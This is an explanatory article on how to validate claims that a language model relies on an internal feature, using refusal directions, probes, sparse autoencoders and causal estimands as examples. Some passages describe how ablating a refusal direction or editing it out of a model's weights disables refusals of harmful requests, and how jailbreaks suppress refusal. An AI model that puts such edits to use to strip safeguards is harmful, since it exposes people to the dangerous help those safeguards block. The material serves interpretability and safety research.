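# How to validate claims that a model relies on specific internal features

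## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its findings are claims that a model relies on a specific internal feature. For example, researchers report that when a language model declines to help with a crime, the refusal depends on one pattern in the model's internal numbers. If they are right, a developer could watch that pattern for signs of misuse, and an attacker could delete it. Checking such a claim takes several kinds of evidence, which are easy to mistake for one another.

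### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it.

A feature is a direction in activation space, or a subspace spanned by a few directions, that someone claims carries a concept. Researchers look for directions rather than single entries of a residual-stream vector because nothing in the network's arithmetic favours one axis of that space over another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and causally matter to it. The looser definition is more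 convenient when discussing the tests, because under the stricter one a direction can't be called a feature until it has passed them.

Refusal is the standard example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 5, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1, 5). The difference is $r = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

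Now a new prompt produces the activation $x = (5, 5, 2)$. Reading the direction means taking the dot product:

$$\hat r \cdot x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 + 0 \times 2 = 7.$$

The harmful average scores 6.4 on the same measure and the harmless average 1.4, so this prompt looks harmful. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r = (5, 5, 2) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 2).$$

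The new vector scores zero along $\hat r$, and its third entry is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation and apply it at every layer and every token. They also do the reverse by adding $r$, which turns the harmless average (1, 1, 5) into the harmful one, (4, 5, 5). Harmless prompts score about 1.4 in this example, so an ablated activation with a score of zero resembles neither kind of prompt.

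All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts lie along straight lines. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts do, but enough counterexamples to the strong version that they treat linearity as a useful approximation.

### Why single neurons often respond to unrelated things

Neurons, the hidden units inside each layer's multi-layer perceptron, do not always correspond to single concepts. In the most famous case, from early work on image models, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network stores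 features along these directions, each neuron takes part in many features, and the overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity. One is rotation. If a network with two neurons stores two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features even though the two directions are orthogonal.

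The superposition explanation drew stronger criticism in late 2026. In *Neurons Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the founding examples of superposition had been misinterpreted. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, but acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in loss in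 23 open models. Within each dense model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number, so a full account of one token gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron is interpretable. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

The outcome of this dispute matters less than one might expect for checking a claim of reliance, because a description of a neuron can be wrong just as a description of a direction can. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) favors neurons, and reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Yet one of its examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel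 writer John. The existing automated description of what activates that neuron does not mention John.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patches

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from an activation. The toy direction above can serve as a probe that labels an input "harmful" whenever $\hat r \cdot x$ exceeds 3.9, halfway between the two averages. Probes need labelled examples, so they can find only properties that researchers have thought to label.

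A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}} z,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero, each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that latent's direction. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the activation. Training minimises the average of

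$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Barez and colleagues explain that because the penalty used instead depends on size as well as number, a latent can have a low value even when its concept is plainly present. Later designs drop or rework the penalty for that reason. Latents also have no labels, so a person or another model has to guess each one's meaning from the text that activates it.

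Activation patching changes a model's activations, which probes and autoencoders only observe. The experimenter saves an activation from one run of the model and copies it into another. If the model normally refuses a harmful request but complies when it receives the activation from a harmless request, then something in the copied activation matters for refusing. Copying the whole vector transfers everything it carries, but a narrower patch can change only the suspected feature. In the toy example, the narrower patch would lower the score along $\hat r$ from 7 to the harmless value of 1.4, turning (5, 5, 2) into (1.64, 0.52, 2). Unlike ablation, this leaves the feature at a value that ordinary prompts produce.

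### Four claims about refusal

Someone who announces a "refusal feature" may be making any of four claims:

- A probe can decode something about refusal from the activations.
- The method has found a stable feature, one that would turn up again with fresh prompts or a fresh training run.
- The model uses that feature when it refuses.
- The finding is good enough for some purpose, such as catching dangerous requests.

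Decoding is the easiest to show, but it is the weakest evidence that a model relies on a feature. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. Even a probe that does detect harmfulness may not predict what the model will do. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the model's safety training, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A harmfulness probe would then correctly classify the request as harmful, even though the model would not refuse it.

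The claim that a feature is stable raises the question of analytical validity, which is whether the method measures the feature accurately, repeatably, and better than a random direction would. The term comes from medical testing, where people also confuse analytical validation with other kinds of validation. *Qualification to regulators is what validation means to scientists*, an essay on biomarkers, advises readers of any call for large-scale validation to check that it means something other than analytical validation.

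For refusal, the measured direction depends heavily on the prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs came close to 0. These differences don't make any one direction unreliable, but "the refusal direction" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which refusals were used to compute it. The measuring procedure can also fail without an obvious sign. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a measurement that indicated a signal was absent at a position where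 it could not detect the signal even in the positive control, the test case included to show that the measurement works.

A model relies on a feature only if the feature is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way the claim predicts. A direction can be repeatable and still fail this test, since side effects of the computation are as easy to measure as causes. Arditi and colleagues have strong evidence of causal relevance. Across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating one direction per model cut refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers had picked each direction from many candidates partly for its effect on refusal, but they tested it on separate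 prompts, so the selection does not explain the result.

The evidence for the word "single" in their title is weaker. Joad and colleagues found that steering a model along any of their 11 directions raised refusals on harmful and benign prompts in nearly the same way, so successful steering doesn't show which of these directions the model normally uses. When they ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories, such as requests that were incomplete or beyond the models' abilities. Ablating one direction is therefore enough to switch off the refusal of harmful requests in these models, but that direction doesn't account for all refusals.

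A feature with proven causal relevance can still be of little practical help. It is fit for use only if it supports a specific decision better than the available alternatives. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B's weights, harmful requests succeeded 79.9% of the time without the model's default system prompt and 22.6% with it, so anyone estimating the danger from such an edit would need to know whether the model will run with that prompt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a team that already has the labels would have little reason to use them.

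To validate a claim that a model relies on a feature, it makes sense to establish analytical validity first, then causal relevance, then fitness for use. An intervention on a badly measured feature tests a different claim, and an edit based on a mere correlate may change nothing. Some uses can skip a step. For example, a probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right times, and it may do that by reading a signal the model ignores. The order is a convenience with no official standing, and published schemes use different categories. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), which uses medical imaging as its test case, checks consistency, plausibility and fidelity before usefulness and sets no passing thresholds. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive validity.

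### Faithfulness and ground truth

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks sensible to a person. In medical imaging, the two can differ greatly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that models that read tissue slides sometimes rely on pen marks or the scanner's colour profile. If a model relies on pen marks, an explanation that highlights them is faithful, even though it is medically worthless. An explanation that highlights tumour cells instead would be false, but it would reassure a pathologist.

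Scoring faithfulness directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the network's features or mechanism. Nobody has this for a production language model, because its developers chose the training procedure and data, but training produced the features. Human labels can't substitute for ground truth. A label such as "harmful" describes the request, and the network may sort requests by some distinction that people have no word for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features, but the researcher chooses how long the list is, and a low reconstruction error shows only that the candidates add up to roughly the right vector. Other candidates could add up to the same one. Researchers can build small networks around a known mechanism and score their methods on those, but they then have to argue that the scores carry over to models whose mechanisms nobody designed.

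## Stating a claim that evidence can test

Without ground truth, researchers have to test a claim about a production model with experiments. The claim "This is the refusal feature" is too vague to test this way, because an experiment that refutes one of its possible meanings may not refute the others.

### Estimands, interventions and equivalence classes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose borrowing the vocabulary of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. The central term is the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it perfectly. "Does the model use this direction?" does not name a quantity. "By how much does ablating this direction lower the share of harmful requests that the model refuses?" does:

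$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[R(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[R(x) \mid \mathrm{do}(h := h')\big].$$

Here $P$ is the population of prompts, and $R(x)$ is 1 if the model refuses prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{do}(h := h')$ means the experimenter overwrites the activation $h$ with an edited version $h'$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If a model refuses 95 of 100 sampled prompts without the edit and 10 of the same 100 with it, the estimate of $\tau$ is 0.85.

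Drug trials also use the term "estimand". The US drug regulator, the FDA, advises trial designers to match the estimand to the clinical question and to plan for events such as a patient stopping the treatment. Ablation experiments need similar planning. If the edited model answers some prompts with gibberish, counting the gibberish as compliance inflates the effect, while dropping those prompts changes the population of prompts being studied.

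The experimenter also has to specify the intervention. Joshi and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change the prompt, the activations, a learned feature such as an SAE latent, or the model's weights. "Remove this latent" can describe two different experiments, because the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from the original activation $h$ by an error $e = h - \hat h$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that replacing $h$ with an edited reconstruction deletes $e$ as well, so the measured effect combines removing the latent with removing the error. The experimenter can preserve the error by keeping the original $h$ and adding to it only the change in the latent's contribution.

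An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. For example, the 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues are equivalent when judged by steering alone, and separating them requires a different experiment. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every explanation consistent with the evidence. The effect of steering can therefore be identifiable even when the direction that the model normally uses is not.

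### The three rungs of Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example.

To establish an association, researchers only observe the model. They test whether an activation $h$ in some layer helps to predict refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ records whether the model refused. If it does, they can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network may influence both the activation and the model's answer.

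Two recent experiments illustrate this gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE latents that best matched a truth probe with the latents that mattered most to the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating latents that only the probe relied on mostly changed the probe's reading, and affected the answers less than ablating latents that mattered to both. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will flip its answer. One direction had a statistically significant validation score of 0.632, but ablating it changed nothing. Another, in a different model, scored 0.778, and ablating it cut flips by 4.8 percentage points. The study included only three ablations, which is too few to show how good a probe has to be before its direction is likely to affect the model's behavior.

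At the intervention rung, researchers change the activation and compare $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with the normal refusal rate. A difference justifies the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the effect extends to new jailbreaks or other models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeated the ablation of a refusal direction on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but refusal was harder to separate from the models' general abilities than in ordinary chat models.

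A difference also doesn't show that the direction is *the* mechanism. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Joshi and colleagues object that an average effect can't establish necessity, which they treat as a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt. Barez and colleagues instead define necessity by the ablation test itself, which checks whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses. A researcher who calls a feature necessary should therefore specify which meaning they intend and which prompts the claim covers. The safety direction is at most necessary for refusing harmful requests, not for refusing incomplete or impossible ones.

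A claim on the counterfactual rung concerns a single run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, the claim might be that the model would have refused the same prompt if one activation had been different. Pearl's method is to infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, change the activation, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching only makes the change, so it remains on the intervention rung.

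That is stricter than necessary. A neural network is a known program, and in principle the same prompt produces the same activations every time. If the model always outputs its most likely token, rerunning the prompt with the patched activation computes the counterfactual directly. But most chat models choose tokens partly at random, which adds a hidden factor. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time, both before and after an edit. The edit may have changed none of the individual answers, or it may have reversed every one. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, however many trials the experimenter runs.

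*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by assuming that the model adds a random number to each token's score and outputs the token with the highest total. The researchers infer which random numbers could have produced the observed text, then rerun the edited model with those numbers. They acknowledge that other assumptions would give different counterfactuals. Under this assumption, edits meant to change only one thing, such as gender, also changed unrelated parts of the text.

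Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To determine whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first decide which activation counts as recognising harm, and that is usually the claim being tested.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. Language models annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking, and rated 53.5% as open to a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This figure depends heavily on how the words are interpreted. The annotation rules place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the paper's own checklist for researchers places it under association. When seven models applied the rules independently, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The study is reasonable evidence that the field's wording is loose, but Joshi and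 colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

### What each method takes for granted

Even with the right rung, inferring a mechanism from a result requires assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the main ones for four families of methods. One family, causal abstraction, tests whether a simple causal diagram, such as "harmful request, therefore refuse", matches the network. Researchers search for the part of the activations that corresponds to "harmful request", swap that part between two runs, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

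| Method | Assumptions in Lin and Liu's list | How one could fail for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patched components cover all the causal pathways; the patch doesn't switch on dormant parallel circuits; the behavioural score captures the property of interest | The score counts only "I cannot" and misses refusals in other words |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the model's own features and is not an arbitrary rotation of them; latents don't split into simpler ones; each latent stands for one concept; the dictionary contains every feature that matters causally | A "refusal" latent turns out to be a blend of several kinds of refusal |
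| Causal abstraction | The match between network and diagram survives interventions; the search has found a real match and not a statistical artefact | The match holds only on the prompts used in the search |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | Ablation has no effect because other directions carry the same information |

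The assumption about the behavioural score can fail. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT into two groups of features and ablated each. At a late layer, ablating the group tied to harmful content changed some refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A score based on stock phrases could count those warnings as compliance and exaggerate the effect of the ablation.

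Some claims need fewer assumptions than others. A component can have a large effect on refusal even if other components contribute too, so a claim about the size of its effect doesn't require the patched components to cover every pathway. Similarly, adding a given vector to an activation has the same effect whichever dictionary the vector came from. Lin and Liu therefore overreach when they argue that, if no autoencoder dictionary is the correct one, attributing causal behaviour to individual features is unjustified. The lack of a correct dictionary does undermine the claim that a latent is one of the model's own basic units, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

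### Do papers disclose their assumptions?

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers chosen to cover the four families. One coder searched the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separately arguing why it identified the mechanism, and three more did so in part.

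They then extended the audit to 30 papers and two coders, who worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Again, neither coder recorded a dedicated section. This second zero is almost no evidence that such sections are absent, since nobody could find a section of the main text by reading an abstract. The coders also disagreed often. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

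| Question put to the coders | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What type of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove the claim false? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric stand in for an argument about identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of 30 papers used a metric in place of an argument, depending on how they settled labelling disagreements. When another coder relabelled the 30 papers, agreement with the settled labels on disclosure was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this poor agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to spot. A vague rubric would produce the same disagreement, and so would having coders judge papers they had not read in full.

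Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the ten papers. Even if they had drawn the papers at random, such sections could still appear in up to about a quarter of the literature. The audit makes it plausible that prominent papers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but it can't show how common the practice is across the field, and it doesn't test whether the unstated assumptions are false.

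### Is validation different from identification?

Lin and Liu summarize their argument as "Validation is not identification". A validation metric measures what an intervention changed. Identification is the argument that this change singles out the proposed mechanism over its rivals. Their best example is a known illusion in which patching a direction changes the behaviour as expected even though the model doesn't normally depend on that direction.

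An ablation experiment can establish the effect of an edit with fewer assumptions than are needed to claim "this is the mechanism". The researcher runs the same prompts with and without the edit and decides which activations to change, so no hidden third factor can explain the difference between the two runs. If ablating a direction reduces refusals by 85 percentage points, the experiment has identified the effect of that edit on those prompts, provided the score recognises a refusal. Further assumptions are needed only to infer the direction's role in normal operation from that effect.

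Some validation tests also help with identification because they rule out a specific rival explanation. For example, an ablation may succeed only because any edit of that kind would disrupt refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tested this by ablating random directions, which barely changed the refusal score. It also describes a planned, stricter control that uses a direction computed in the same way from two sets of harmless inputs. This direction shares the geometry of the real one but contains no contrast in harm. Without such a control, a large ablation effect does not rule out the rival explanation.

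### Predictions that separate two readings

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and modest changes of input, and predictive if it specifies what will happen in untested conditions.

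One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence gives no gender, but Spanish requires one. Researchers trace the masculine "el" to one neuron and want to know whether the model chose it because the sentence mentions a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit all the data equally well. Both claims are falsifiable, and evidence for both will keep replicating on similar sentences.

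New inputs can separate the two readings. If the neuron detects doctors, it should respond to a female doctor and not to a male nurse, and if it detects men, it should do the reverse. Lee and colleagues use the sentence "the doctor is the man", which can't separate the readings because its subject is both a doctor and a man. The second reading also wouldn't show that the model is unbiased, although they suggest it might. Something earlier in the network still classified the doctor with the stethoscope as male, either because of the profession or because masculine is the default in Spanish.

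A refusal feature raises the same problem. In ordinary chat data, harmful requests and refused requests are nearly the same set, so a direction that tracks one will appear to track the other. A researcher can distinguish the two by testing the direction on successful jailbreaks, which are harmful but not refused, and on harmless requests that the model refuses. The type of text also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted data failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

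They also judge four families of methods against their three standards and conclude that none currently meets all three. They present these verdicts as a grid of ticks, crosses and "maybes" with no scoring rule, so the verdicts are better read as informed opinion than as measurement.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

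Psychologists disagree about what such evidence has to show. Freiesleben (2026) describes three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. For Cronbach and Meehl, a trait gets its meaning from its expected relations to other traits, and a valid test reproduces those relations. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the score. Borsboom's account, the most demanding, requires that the trait exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Claims about internal features are closest to Borsboom's account, since interventions can test for causes inside the network. Freiesleben considers the existing results too narrow to establish broad capabilities such as reasoning.

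The psychologists' idea of discriminant evidence applies directly to probes. A score for one concept should not change when only a different, correlated concept changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with simple arithmetic why accuracy can't establish this. Let $T$ be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and let $N$ be 1 for rude requests and 0 for polite ones. The score $T + 0.5N$ is at least 1 for every harmful request and at most 0.5 for every harmless one. It therefore separates the two groups as perfectly as $T$ alone does, but it also rises with rudeness.

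Klein found the same pattern in real probes. Some were trained to score service quality in restaurant reviews, using data in which good service usually went with good food. Rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, across the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically tied with the most accurate one. Training on data without this correlation removed much of the effect. These tests show what the scores respond to in the text, but not what the model does with the information.

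### A refusal claim in full

The remaining choice is how to measure refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* uses the first token of the answer. With $\mathcal R$ for a list of refusal openers such as "Sorry", $\mathcal C$ for a list of compliance openers such as "Sure", and $z_t$ for the model's raw score for token $t$, the measure is

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal C} e^{z_t}.$$

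A higher $G$ means a stronger tendency to refuse. The measure takes little compute and suited the model, Qwen2.5-Omni, because all 300 of its recorded refusals began with "I'm". It could miss a refusal that begins "This is a dangerous request", so testing a claim about refusal itself requires someone to judge whole answers.

A researcher can restate "This is the refusal feature" as a testable claim: "In Gemma-2-9B-IT, setting the activations' component along direction $\hat r$ to its average on harmless requests lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 40 points more than the same edit along a control direction." These thresholds are examples, and the researcher should choose the actual ones before running the test.

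| Part of the claim | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Single-turn harmful requests in English, drawn at random from a named dataset and kept apart from the prompts used to compute $\hat r$; no system prompt; the model always outputs its most likely token |
| Intervention | At every layer and token, replace the activation's score along $\hat r$ with the average score of harmless prompts at that layer, and leave everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged |
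| Control | The same edit along directions computed from two sets of harmless prompts |
| Metric | The share of answers that human raters, unaware of which edit the model received, judge to be refusals in any wording; $G$ as a secondary measure |
| Assumptions | Raters recognise refusals reliably; the edit leaves the model coherent, which the researcher checks on harmless prompts; the dataset represents the requests that the claim is about |
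| Left open | Whether other directions would work as well; whether the result holds for other models, languages or kinds of refusal |
| Refuted if | The 95% confidence interval for the fall in refusals lies wholly below 50 points, or the interval for its lead over the control lies wholly below 40 |

If the edited model produces gibberish on more than, say, 5% of prompts, the test neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the researcher needs a less disruptive intervention.

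## Whether the method finds a real and repeatable feature

An interpretability method returns features whether or not the network uses them. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents, for example, always returns 16,384 directions. Before testing what a direction does, a researcher should therefore check whether the method finds the same feature when run again, and whether it does better than a deliberately weakened version of itself that could not have learned the feature.

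Most of the evidence concerns SAEs, because training an SAE starts from random weights and two runs can learn different features. A difference of averages, like the refusal direction $\hat r$, has no random start, so the same prompts always give the same vector. Its repeatability can only be tested with new prompts.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary is normally unrelated to latent 12 in another. Researchers match them by direction instead. The simple method matches each latent to the one in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity. The stricter method pairs the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. The choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got nearly the same matches.

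The usual cutoff for a match is a cosine of 0.7. Bussmann, Leask and colleagues (2024) say in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that they chose it somewhat arbitrarily, but they give two reasons. It is close to $1/\sqrt 2$, the cosine at which a vector's components along and perpendicular to the other direction have equal length, and it is roughly the point at which adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one stops improving the reconstruction. By this rule, most of the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared, with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, would count as different features. They are still far more similar than random vectors, which typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero in a space of thousands of dimensions.

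### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs used the same training text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Each latent has a decoder vector, which is its direction, and an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{in}}$), which determines when it is active. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if both vectors matched those of the same latent in an SAE trained with a different seed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this test, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Training with more seeds produced more matches, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of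 an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents look sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the feature existed.

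These were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised $k$, and it rose with longer training. It was higher in older designs that use the penalty on latent size. This helps explain why Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size. They used SAEs of the older type, many of them small, and compared only decoder vectors.

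An overall percentage doesn't tell a researcher whether one particular latent can be trusted. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the model GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a match for each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

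Here $e_i$ is the decoder vector of the anchor's latent $i$, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in rerun $k$. The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the reruns, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training shrank this unstable group, but it levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Few projects can do 95 reruns, and a handful gives only weak evidence that a latent is repeatable. If a latent reappears in five reruns out of five, the 95% lower confidence bound on its true rate of reappearance is only 55%. Showing that the rate is at least 95%, at the same confidence level, would require it to reappear in 59 reruns out of 59.

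### Why a feature might fail to return

The unstable latents in GPT-2 mattered less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents also tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

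However, the unstable latents of one run spanned a region of activation space that also covered those of other runs, so the latents weren't simply noise. The SAEs had found the same region and divided it up differently.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2).$$

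The second set also consists of three perpendicular unit vectors and spans the same space as the first. But the highest cosine between any vector in one set and any vector in the other is 2/3, just under the cutoff, so the test would count no features as shared between the two runs.

To test whether this mechanism could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of reruns. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make their latents unstable, though they acknowledge that some unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

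If a rerun recovers the subspace that a "refusal latent" belonged to but not the latent itself, the researcher can still make a claim about the subspace but should drop the claim about the latent.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

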